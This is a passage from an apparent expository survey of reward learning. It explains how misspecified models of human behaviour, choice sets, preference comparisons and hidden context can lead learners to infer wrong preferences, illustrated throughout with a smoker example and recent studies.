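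Under the strict standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong value of $\beta$, and the entropy model tolerates only a wrong $\alpha$. This follows from a general result in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023). If a model meets the chosen standard when it is correct, the errors it tolerates are exactly those equivalent to making a harmless change to the reward function and then applying the model as usual. A wrong $\beta$ multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which doesn't change the ranking. In the kiosk example, halving $\beta$ doubled the gap. The true noise level may even depend on the person's reward function. For example, she could be careful if her reward function were about money and careless if it were about food, but if it covered both, she would have to be equally careful with each.

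Under the looser standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates a much wider range of behaviour. In every state, the person must take each action with nonzero probability and take the best actions most often, but her behaviour can otherwise follow any pattern. Skalse and Abate think many algorithms could also handle actions she never takes by treating them as very rare.

| Model | Errors tolerated if all policies must rank correctly | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must be right |
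|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong $\beta$ | Any, if the best actions are always the likeliest |
| Maximal causal entropy | Wrong $\alpha$ | Some, but with no simple description |

The looser guarantee covers occasional mistakes but not habitual ones. If the smoker wants to quit but buys cigarettes on five days out of seven, she takes the worse action at the kiosk more often than the better one, and a Boltzmann learner will infer that she prefers to buy. The trip to town also breaks the condition. If she follows the entropy model and goes to town 55% of the time, a Boltzmann learner will infer that town is worth 0.19 more than home, when it is actually worth 0.5 less.

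### A wrong discount rate

Suppose a person can take a reward of 6 now or 10 one step later. Her discount factor is 0.5, so the later reward is worth 5 to her today, and she takes the 6. A learner that assumes optimal choice and a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the later reward is at most 6 / 0.9, or about 6.67, which rules out the true value of 10.

A Boltzmann learner infers a specific wrong value for the later reward. With $\beta = 1$, the person takes the early reward about 73% of the time, which implies a gap of 1 between the two options. The learner solves $6 - 0.9x = 1$ and values the later reward at 5.56 instead of 10. If a machine using this estimate could deliver either reward at the same moment, it would choose the 6 for her, though she would have chosen the 10.

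An error of this size is plausible. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely. Smaller errors look harmless in this example. If her true factor were 0.89 and the learner assumed 0.9, it would value the later reward at 9.89.

But the learner in this example has only one unknown number to find. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner can consider any reward function, then any error in the discount factor, however small, removes the guarantee that the learned reward function will differ from the true one by less than 0.5. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that the two functions are almost unrelated. The result applies to any model whose predictions potential shaping leaves unchanged, which includes all three standard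 models, and to every environment except those in which actions have no effect on what happens next.

A small error in the assumed discount factor can matter when a reward function contains a large reward followed by a large penalty. Suppose the smoker can walk home directly or stop at the kiosk on the way. Take any reward function, add 890 for reaching the kiosk and subtract 1,000 at the following step. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 cannot tell the altered function from the original by her choices, because the penalty is worth exactly 890 when she decides whether to stop. If her real discount factor is 0.9, the penalty is worth 900, so the altered function gives stopping a net penalty of 10, which could outweigh every ordinary reason she has to visit the kiosk. With a larger reward and penalty, a discount error of one part in a million could cause the same reversal.

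### A wrong picture of what actions do

A learner also needs a transition model, which describes where each action leads. Skalse and Abate illustrate how this model can go wrong with a grid on which a person moves up, down, left or right. On slippery ground, a step to the right takes her right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way.

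One reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any move that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a move directly right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On slippery ground, both functions average 1 for a step right, −1 for a step left and 0 for a step up or down, so they produce identical behaviour. On firm ground there are no diagonal moves, so the second function rewards going left.

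As with discounting, even a slight error in the transition model means there is no guarantee that the learner's own error will be below 0.5. This formal result applies to any behavioural model whose predictions depend only on the average reward of each action, which includes almost every sensible model.

False beliefs create the same problem, because people plan with their own transition model. The smoker may believe that one cigarette at a party will have no consequences. Suppose the learner's transition model correctly predicts that one cigarette usually leads her back to a pack a day. If the learner assumes that she plans with this same model, it will infer that she wants to go back to a pack a day.

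### Nearly identical behaviour

Skalse and Abate show that a model whose predictions are always close to what people do is guaranteed to be safe only if very different reward functions always lead to clearly different behaviour under that model. No continuous model has this property, and a model is continuous as long as a tiny change in the reward function never causes a jump in behaviour.

The reason is easiest to see when the smoker is nearly indifferent between buying a pack and not buying one. If buying is worth 0.01 more to her than not buying, a Boltzmann-rational smoker with $\beta = 1$ buys 50.25% of the time. If it is worth 0.01 less, she buys 49.75% of the time. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but an observer would need about 160,000 visits to the kiosk to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. A slight error in the assumed model of her choices would be enough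 to make the observer mistake one for the other, however many visits it saw.

An error about a person's preferences does her little harm if she is close to indifferent, but her behaviour alone does not show whether she is. Behaviour depends on the reward gap multiplied by $\beta$, so a strong preference in a very erratic person looks the same as a weak preference in a steadier one. Considering only reward functions above some minimum size does not help, because a designer can always reach that size by adding potential shaping, which does not change how the person behaves.

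### Modelling known biases

If the standard models are fragile, researchers can try to describe people's biases and build them into the model. In the work behind the donut store and vegetarian café example, Evans and colleagues gave their learner a range of possible people who differed in their utilities, beliefs about which restaurants were open, level of noise and degree of hyperbolic discounting. A reward $d$ steps away was worth $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, where a larger $k$ meant greater impatience. The learner used Bayesian inference to work out which combinations best explained a person's route through the town.

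Impatient people came in two types. A "naive" person does not foresee that her preferences will change. She sets out for the café by the shortest route, but passes a donut store on the way and goes in. A "sophisticated" person foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

A naive person's lapse can reveal more about her preferences than perfect self-control would. Suppose $k = 1$, and let $C$ be the value of the café and $D$ the value of a donut. She starts four steps from one donut store and seven steps from the café. She sets out for the café, which shows that $C/8$ exceeds $D/5$. When she is three steps from the café and one step from a second donut store, she goes for a donut instead, which shows that $D/2$ exceeds $C/4$. Leaving noise aside, the café must be worth between 1.6 and 2 times as much to her as a donut. If a patient person had walked straight to the café,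 the learner would know only that she preferred it, not by how much.

In *Human Irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) examined this effect across many biases from the psychological literature. They simulated the biases by altering the equation an ideal planner uses to value its actions, then tried to infer the simulated people's rewards. When the learner had the correct model of a bias, it could learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. When it treated a systematic bias as random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Skalse and Abate add that the errors in these experiments shrank as the learner's model became more accurate, which is more encouraging than their own theorems.

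Researchers can check such inferences exactly in simulations, because they chose the rewards themselves. No record exists of a real person's true reward, so Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard. In their first experiment, 120 people saw routes like the two above, after earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four possible explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for the direct route and avoiding temptation for the longer one.

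In the second experiment, 31 people wrote explanations for the direct route and 40 for a longer one, without seeing any earlier episodes. This time, participants cited mistaken beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. For example, several people supposed the walker had set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The model's three most plausible explanations matched the participants' in each case.

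In the third experiment, 50 people judged the earlier case of two visits to the donut store and one to the café. Of these, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is close to the model's 0.59, but the margin of error of seven percentage points makes the result compatible with an even split. The result does show that many people don't assume the most frequent choice is the favourite. It is weaker evidence of who was right, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement. Liu and colleagues' finding that people overestimate each other's rationality is another reason to want one.

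### Learning the planner from data

Listing biases by hand takes a long time, and the list may never be complete. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn a person's planner from demonstrations. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning the planner and the reward function together without further assumptions, so the experiments added some. One was that the learner already knew the person's rewards for certain tasks. It used those tasks to learn how she plans, then inferred her rewards in other tasks. Another was that she was close to optimal, which the learner used as a starting point and then adjusted.

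A learned planner could give better inferences than a wrong assumption about the person's bias. But a neural network only approximates planning, and replacing an exact planning algorithm with a network lost much more accuracy than learning the bias gained. The researchers recommended a compromise between learning from data and building in what psychologists already know.

These experiments used small simulated worlds and the neural networks of their time, and language models have since changed what a designer can build into a model of human choice. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, for example, the language model supplies possibilities that Evans and colleagues had to specify themselves, which makes it much easier to consider unusual motives or beliefs. The method still needs an explicit model of how people plan.

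Better prediction alone would not remove the difficulty, because the result about nearly identical behaviour covers every continuous model, including a neural network that forecasts human choices almost perfectly. The discounting result might not apply to a learned model that discounts in a non-standard way, as people probably do. Skalse and Abate leave open whether hyperbolic discounting has a similar problem.

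### Mistakes about the options

A learner can model correctly how a person chooses and still be wrong about which options she had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), which builds on Jeon and colleagues' treatment of all feedback as a choice from a set, classifies these errors by how the assumed set of options differs from the real one. Some kinds of error neither helped nor harmed on average, while others led the learner to infer the opposite of the truth.

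The Boltzmann formula shows how both results can arise. Suppose a cigarette is worth 2 to the smoker, nicotine gum 1 and nothing 0, with $\beta = 1$. One week the kiosk is out of cigarettes, so she buys gum 73% of the time and leaves with nothing 27% of the time. A learner that assumes cigarettes were on sale will infer from her never buying any that she likes them least of the three, when she likes them most. Further weeks of the same data will make it more confident in this error.

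Now suppose the learner makes the reverse mistake. The kiosk sells cigarettes, but the learner doesn't know this and has records only of the visits on which she bought gum or nothing. Her odds of choosing gum over nothing are still $e$ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, because in the Boltzmann formula a third option does not affect the odds between the other two. The learner's beliefs about gum are therefore correct, though it learns nothing about cigarettes.

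Adding options to be on the safe side can therefore be the more dangerous error for a designer. It is also easy to make, because people often fail to notice options that an observer can see. For example, a smoker who doesn't go to a free clinic two streets away may never have heard of it, so staying away doesn't show that they turned it down.

### Decisions under uncertainty

People often have to act before they know the facts, and Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that this can help a learner infer their preferences. They consider repeated yes-or-no decisions in which one answer is correct but the person cannot be sure which, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

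The learner must infer how the person weighs two possible mistakes. Let $c$ be the loss from acting when she should not have, and $1-c$ the loss from failing to act when she should. The best rule is to act whenever the probability that action is needed is at least $c$. Suppose the smoker sees a doctor about a cough whenever she puts the chance of serious illness at 20% or more. Then $c = 0.2$, and she considers a missed illness four times as bad as a wasted appointment.

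A learner can find $c$ by looking for the probability at which her decisions switch. The number of decisions it needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the true value, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, is

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon},$$

where $p_c$ measures how often she faces cases close to her threshold. If the probabilities she meets range evenly from 0 to 1, then 74 decisions are enough to find $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If she always knows for certain whether she is ill, no number of decisions will do. Anyone who dislikes both kinds of mistake goes to the doctor when ill and stays at home when well, whatever the value of $c$.

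The method also works for some systematic errors. For example, a hurried doctor may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. The same formula applies if the learner is given the list of tests the doctor uses and the doctor uses them as well as possible. If the learner has to infer which tests the doctor ignores, it needs many more decisions, and their number grows with $1/\epsilon^2$. It also needs a technical condition which ensures that different combinations of ignored tests and decision threshold can be distinguished.

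Laidlaw and Russell also considered the vaguer assumption that the person's decisions are close to the best possible. Even unlimited data then don't determine $c$, which agrees with Skalse and Abate's result on nearly identical behaviour. A learner can correct for a known kind of mistake, even a large one, but if it is given only that the person's mistakes are small, it can't determine which way to correct.

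The result covers single decisions with two possible answers. It assumes that the learner knows how likely each answer is to be correct in every case, and that the person minimises her expected loss. The smoker's decision about her cough fits these conditions reasonably well, but her purchases at the kiosk do not, because she rarely doubts what is in the packet.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

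Skalse and Abate's theorems describe what could happen to a learner, but an actual learner might rarely meet such cases. This objection applies most to the result about nearly identical behaviour, because its proof relies on near-indifference or on large loans that hide the near-indifference.

The discounting and transition results are harder to dismiss because they hold for every true reward function, not only for a smoker with unusual preferences. Whatever the true function is, some other function fits the same behaviour but ranks policies very differently once the discount factor or the transition model changes.

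The theorems do not address how likely a learner is to choose that other function. Few methods would explain a visit to the kiosk by a reward of 890 followed by a penalty of 1,000 if a simpler explanation were available. But Skalse and Abate find that preferring some reward functions over others is not enough to solve the problem, because the true function might be one the learner disfavours. The guarantees can improve when the true function and the learner's guesses both come from a restricted set. For example, if reward can depend only on the current state and action, it cannot be moved between the outcomes of a single action, and the proof about wrong transition models no longer applies. If only one transition in the environment carries a reward, potential shaping is also impossible. Even then, under the strict standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only errors that amount to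 a change in $\beta$ for each reward function in the set.

Other researchers have reached milder conclusions by making stronger assumptions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small, carefully chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identified conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions is obscure and may not hold in typical cases, that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, and that the distance measure can give a small distance between two opposite reward functions. These objections are fair, though simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that errors often do shrink gradually as the model improves.

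The theorems show that a good behavioural model does not guarantee a good reward function, but they predict the average error poorly. That error depends on the person's mistakes and on which reward functions the learner considers. Restricting those functions is probably the most practical protection, but it adds another assumption that we cannot test by observing behaviour, because the excluded functions fit the smoker's purchases as well as the remaining ones do.

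## Should preferences be learned from choices, comparisons or statements?

A designer who wants to know whether a smoker would rather quit could look at what she buys, ask her to compare two possible futures, or let her explain in her own words. Economists call a preference inferred from choices "revealed" and one that a person reports "stated". Comparisons fall in between, because the person makes a choice but usually doesn't experience the outcome.

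Choices have consequences, which gives people a reason to take them seriously. But to infer what someone wants from a choice, a learner has to assume that she knew her options and wasn't acting out of craving, habit or error. Choices also give evidence only about the options that were available. A smoker's purchases, for example, can't show what she would think of a harmless cigarette that nobody sells yet.

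A statement can cover that cigarette, and one sentence can express a rule that would take hundreds of purchases to establish. But the learner has to assume that she knows what she wants, is honest about it and words it well. She may tell her doctor that she is trying to quit because doctors like to hear it. Honest people also leave things out. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out.

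With comparisons, the designer picks both options, so it is at least clear what the judge was choosing between. Interpreting the answer still requires knowing which question the judge was answering. If somebody shows the smoker two possible evenings and asks which is better, she could take "better" to mean more enjoyable, healthier or more sensible, and her answer might depend on which meaning she uses.

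### Lottery choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang directly compared choices with statements. Their 267 subjects, all US adults, chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, usually because one lottery was plainly better; five were hard; and six tested for known departures from standard economic theory. Subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute writing. The agent's choices could affect their bonus, so they had a reason to write clearly.

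Finally, the subjects made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these as the benchmark. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, predicted the new choices, one from the subject's 13 earlier choices and the other from the written prompt.

| What the agent had to go on | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
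| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point gap between choices and prompts is small, less than half a question in 13, but it is statistically reliable and appeared for easy, hard and behavioural pairs. The more practical result is that two choices were enough to match a prompt if they came from the hard or behavioural pairs. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to each subject's 13 choices, scored 75%, so the language model learned about as much from the choices as economists can.

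Ellis and Huang attribute the gap between prompts and choices to how the subjects wrote their prompts. When Claude wrote the prompt, with the same information and instructions as the subject, the result was statistically indistinguishable from using the choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' prompts. The subjects used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did. The researchers had already excluded six people whose prompts contained no useful information, which if anything favours the subjects' prompts.

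Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, prompts worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage for people who showed patterns like the Allais paradox. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so in standard theory her preference should not switch. Subjects had four opportunities to switch in either direction. Each switch was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for prompts but only 2.6 points for choices. Among people who never switched, the two methods did about equally well. Choices may work better for people who switch because their preferences have more parts, and a person can act on all of them without being able to list them.

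Subjects also had to choose which of the two agents would act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but they misjudged which agent was better or by how much. Letting users decide how to communicate their preferences is therefore a weak safeguard.

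The main results held when the researchers replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but one difference matters for the smoker. When an agent had both the choices and the prompt, and they favored different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. A designer who gives a model both kinds of evidence has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, which should take priority when they conflict.

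### What lottery choices cannot show about values

The experiment scores each method by how well it predicts further choices. This favours learning from choices, because any mistake a person makes consistently will appear both in the choices used for learning and in those used for testing, and so will count as part of her preference. By the same standard, the smoker's purchases this week would probably predict next week's purchases better than her statement "I want to quit".

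The Allais-type subjects raise the same problem. One might write "take the higher average payment", then be tempted by a guaranteed payment a few minutes later and regret choosing it. Another might write the same sentence because it sounded clever, even though it left out her considered dislike of risk. Both prompts would score lower, but only the second misdescribes its writer's preferences. The success of Claude's prompts doesn't resolve this problem either, because Claude wrote them from the subjects' choices. They show that text can carry the information in a set of choices, but not that it captures anything the choices leave out.

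Lotteries are also an unusually simple case, because the screen describes each option completely, the sums are small, and nobody has much reason to be embarrassed by the answer. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that evaluation is harder when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for example because people favour the present or want to look good. It may then be unclear what the person truly prefers, as it is with the smoker. The experiment supports the narrower but useful conclusion that, where people have no reason to disown their choices, a machine can learn as much from a few well-chosen questions as from a written brief.

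### What a judge is comparing

Comparisons seem to avoid these difficulties, because a judge can choose between futures calmly and without craving. But a learner can interpret the same answer in more than one way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to interpret a judge's choice between short clips of behaviour.

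The usual model, which Christiano and colleagues used for their robot and Atari clips, assumes that the judge adds up the rewards within each clip and tends to prefer the larger sum. The alternative assumes that she judges how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. If every action has a certain result, that departure, or regret, is

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

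where $\sigma$ is the clip, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $V^*$ is again the best total reward attainable from a state. A clip in which every decision is the best available has a regret of zero. Both models put their score into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the only difference is what they score.

Suppose a course on quitting smoking starts tonight and won't run again. An evening of smoking is worth 2 to a smoker, and an evening of withdrawal is worth −3. Being a non-smoker afterwards is worth 10, and staying a smoker is worth 0. The highest total she can get is −3 + 10 = 7.

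| Clip | Summed reward | Value of where it ends | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evening of smoking | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| An evening of withdrawal | −3 | 10 | 0 |

The summed-reward model predicts that she will prefer the smoking clip 99.3% of the time, while the regret model predicts that she will prefer the withdrawal clip 99.3% of the time. If she judges by regret and picks withdrawal, a learner that uses the summed-reward model will infer that an evening of withdrawal is 5 better than an evening of smoking, when it is 5 worse. A machine that acted on this inference would try to make her withdrawal last as long as possible.

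Knox and colleagues give a similar example with two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is about to hit a brick wall. In the other, it swerves away and scrapes its side. The first clip has the higher summed reward because it ends before the crash, but most people would probably prefer the second.

### What each model can recover

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable in the sense that, if a judge follows it and compares every possible pair of clips infinitely often, any reward function that best fits her answers has the same optimal policies as the true one. This holds because clips made up entirely of best actions have zero regret and all other clips have more, so the clips she ranks highest reveal the best actions in every state.

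The summed-reward model offers no such guarantee, even when the judge follows it exactly, and they describe three situations in which it fails.

Learning from comparisons can fail when the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose a safe option is worth 0 and a gamble offers an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is better than the safe option only if the prize is worth more than 10. But the judge will rank winning above the safe option, and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, so these rankings don't show whether the gamble is better. Occasional errors would help here, as they did in the example of the smoker ordering drinks.

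It can also fail when the agent's actions affect how long a task lasts. Adding the same reward to every step doesn't change the comparison between two clips of equal length. But suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each move, so it should reach its destination quickly. If the learner adds 2 points to every step, the van gains 1 point for each move and should never arrive.

Finally, when each clip contains only one step, her answers contain no information about how much she discounts the future.

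The guarantee for the regret model assumes that the judge can recognise the best decision when she sees it. That is reasonable for a van on a grid, but for the smoker's life it comes close to assuming that she already knows what the designer hopes to find out. Any false beliefs she has, such as the one about a single cigarette at a party, will also distort her comparisons.

To find out which model people follow, the researchers taught subjects a delivery game in which reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 subjects. They measured each model's average prediction error, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. The summed reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they typically assigned probabilities of about 54% and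 57% to the subjects' actual answers.

The regret model describes people's preferences better, but neither model predicts them well. Both models led to reward functions that produced near-optimal driving when data were plentiful, and the regret model did so more often when data were scarce. The game was designed to make bad driving easy for subjects to spot and the best route hard to find, so it was a fairly demanding test of the regret model.

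### Changing the question to fit the model

Designers can try to influence people to follow a chosen preference model, instead of looking for a model that already describes them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways in the same delivery game. They displayed each clip's summed reward or regret beside it, trained subjects to work out the figure themselves, or changed only the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage preferences based on summed reward, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage preferences based on regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

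| Change | Did answers move towards summed reward? | Did answers move towards regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | Yes | Yes |
| Train subjects to work it out | Yes | Yes |
| Train them, then switch to a different game | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The first experiment had around 40 people in each group and the others had nine or ten, so the weaker results could easily change in a larger study. The researchers suspect that subjects who learned to calculate regret were too tired to apply it in a new game. The effect of wording was also hard to control. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to focus people on where each path was likely to lead instead moved them significantly towards judging the quality of decisions.

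Making people's answers fit the preference model usually led to better reward functions, but not always. Subjects trained to add up rewards did so faithfully, yet the reward functions learned from their answers were worse than those learned from untrained subjects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of the summed-reward model, where even answers that fit the model exactly can lack the information needed to learn the reward function.

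They say that their changes affect how people express a reward function but not the function itself. This is a fair description of the delivery game, because every subject had learned in advance what moves, coins and destinations were worth, and only the meaning of "prefer" was left open. Rewording the question then corrects the measurement, much as a clearer question improves a survey.

Nobody has told the smoker how much each of her evenings is worth. If a designer rewords the question to ask which evening reflects better decision-making, she may repeat what her doctor would say, and her answer will then reflect someone else's standards instead of her own. Training her to judge by regret is riskier, because the trainer has to use examples of good decisions, and if quitting is one of them, the trainer has supplied the answer. Outside a game, the designer can't display the regret beside each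 clip, because calculating it requires the reward function that the designer is trying to learn.

A designer can check for this by asking about the same evenings in both ways and interpreting each set of answers with the model that matches the question. If both sets lead to the same rewards, the wording probably only clarified what the smoker was being asked. If they don't, at least one question has influenced the answer or measured something else. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer because they complement each other. People who judge by outcome show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and those who judge by decision show that buying the ticket was a bad idea.

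Short questions, such as the one-step hypotheticals Armstrong favours, reduce the room for persuasion but don't remove it. Earlier studies reviewed by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people often adjust their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they think it should have. Comparisons made this way are a kind of statement and have the same weaknesses.

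### Moods and people that the learner cannot see

Answers to even a well-worded question can rest on different criteria. The smoker may compare options on a calm day or during a craving, and if the data don't record which, the learner has to fit one reward function to both. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects the answers but isn't available to the reward model. Examples include a person's mood, the day of the week, the instructions she received and, in pooled data, which person answered.

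Standard preference learning provably aggregates over hidden context using a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda score is the average probability that it wins a comparison with another option. If every pair is compared an unlimited number of times and the reward model can give each option any score, the learned reward ranks the options in the order of their Borda scores.

The proof has one main step, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out in a survey of the field. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model means choosing the rewards that make the observed answers most likely. At that point, for every option $a$,

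$$\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b) = \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-[r(a) - r(b)])}.$$

The left side is the option's observed win rate, summed over its rivals, and the right side is the win rate the fitted rewards predict. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the options by reward must give the same order as ranking them by observed win rate.

Suppose the smoker is calm six days in ten and has a craving on the other four. Each time, she picks whichever option is worth more to her at that moment.

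| Option | Value when calm | Value during a craving | Average value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Nicotine gum | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Cigarette | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The option of having nothing has the highest average value and beats each of the other options in 60% of comparisons. But gum has the highest Borda score, because it beats cigarettes every time. The fitted rewards are about 0.31 for gum, 0 for nothing and −1.24 for a cigarette. They imply that she would choose gum over nothing 58% of the time, but she does so only 40% of the time.

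The ranking also depends on which options the designer includes. If the list has three more flavours of gum, all equally good to her, each flavour shares its wins with the others and its score falls to 0.58. Nothing now comes first, though none of her preferences has changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which can produce any number of near-identical answers to the same question.

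The Borda count has not simply made a mistake, because her answers show the order of her preferences in each mood but not their strength. Suppose having nothing is worth only 3 to her when calm and gum is worth 10 during a craving, with the other values unchanged. She would give exactly the same answers, but gum would have the highest average value, at 5.2 against 1.8 for nothing. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

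The same thing happens when designers pool answers from many people. In one of the paper's examples, a college-advice chatbot learns from customers who are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves most customers a little time but may leave a poorer student unable to afford college.

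Pooling comparisons made under different instructions can do similar damage. Anthropic released a set of comparisons in which half the judges had looked for the more helpful answer and half for the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time. The model trained on harmlessness did so only 4% of the time, but on ordinary requests it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer. The combined model was good at judging helpfulness but still scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time.

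Their remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that something hidden is affecting the judgements. When they ranked answers by the low end of the range, the combined model's preference for harmful answers fell to 13% in the best version, though it became slightly worse at judging helpfulness. For the smoker, this method would give "nothing" a very wide range, showing that her answers depend on something missing from the data, but a designer would still have to find out what it was.

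### What more comparisons cannot settle

Several papers from 2026 make the limits of comparison data more precise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) treats such data as a probability for each pair of options that people compared. Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce these probabilities only if the odds multiply along a chain. In the smoker's case, the odds of nothing over gum, times the odds of gum over a cigarette, should equal the odds of nothing over a cigarette. Her odds of choosing nothing are 1.5 to 1 against either option, so her odds between gum and a cigarette would have to be even. She never prefers a cigarette to gum, so the condition fails badly. Designers can run this check before trusting a reward model. When the condition fails, training finds the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest to the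 data, giving more weight to the pairs that people compared most often.

An even split is harder to interpret. Suppose half of all answers favour gum and half favour nothing. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that three quite different situations can produce this result:

- Everyone answers at random.
- Half the people always choose gum and the other half always choose nothing.
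- Nobody prefers either, but the form requires an answer.

A designer should respond differently to each cause, by averaging out the noise, treating people individually, or asking a different question. If the answers are anonymous and everyone has to choose, no statistical test can distinguish the three causes, however much data there is.

Two changes to the form solve the problem. The first is to ask the same person twice. If people have lasting differences, two people will disagree more often than one person contradicts herself, and the gap between those rates measures how much of the disagreement comes from those differences. In the second situation above, different people disagree half the time and nobody contradicts herself. In the other two, both rates are one half. The second change is to let people answer "neither", which distinguishes the third situation from the other two. Saravanan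 and colleagues prove that a designer needs both changes to measure everything, though they have tested their method only on simulated data.

The same reasoning should apply to one person's moods. If the smoker gives consistent answers throughout a calm afternoon but different ones the next evening, her mood is a more likely explanation than carelessness. The designer would have to make sure she wasn't just repeating her first answers from memory.

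Inattention causes a further ambiguity. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, treats each answer as the product of limited attention and shows that comparisons alone can't generally separate what people value from how closely they looked and what they choose by default. People may split evenly because the options were hard to evaluate rather than because they were indifferent. This matters most for difficult and important decisions, where a learner could mistake confusion for a lack of concern. Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and found more circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) than chance would produce. No single set of scores can represent such preferences.

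For economists, these problems limit how a learned reward can be interpreted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that training a system on preferences doesn't measure anyone's welfare unless there is a separate reason to interpret the learned reward as a measure of welfare. A chatbot can still give better answers after such training, even if its reward model poorly describes what any user wants.

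Richer questions can recover some of what is missing. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the kinds of preferences in a group and how common each one is, but one comparison is not. Asking people to pick the best of three options can achieve something similar, and the time they take to answer gives some information about how strongly they feel. A designer could ask the smoker several questions at one sitting, let her decline to choose, and record whether she was having a craving. The answers would show what she wants with and without a craving, but not which of those preferences should count for more.

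## What counts as a single preference in a person's mind?

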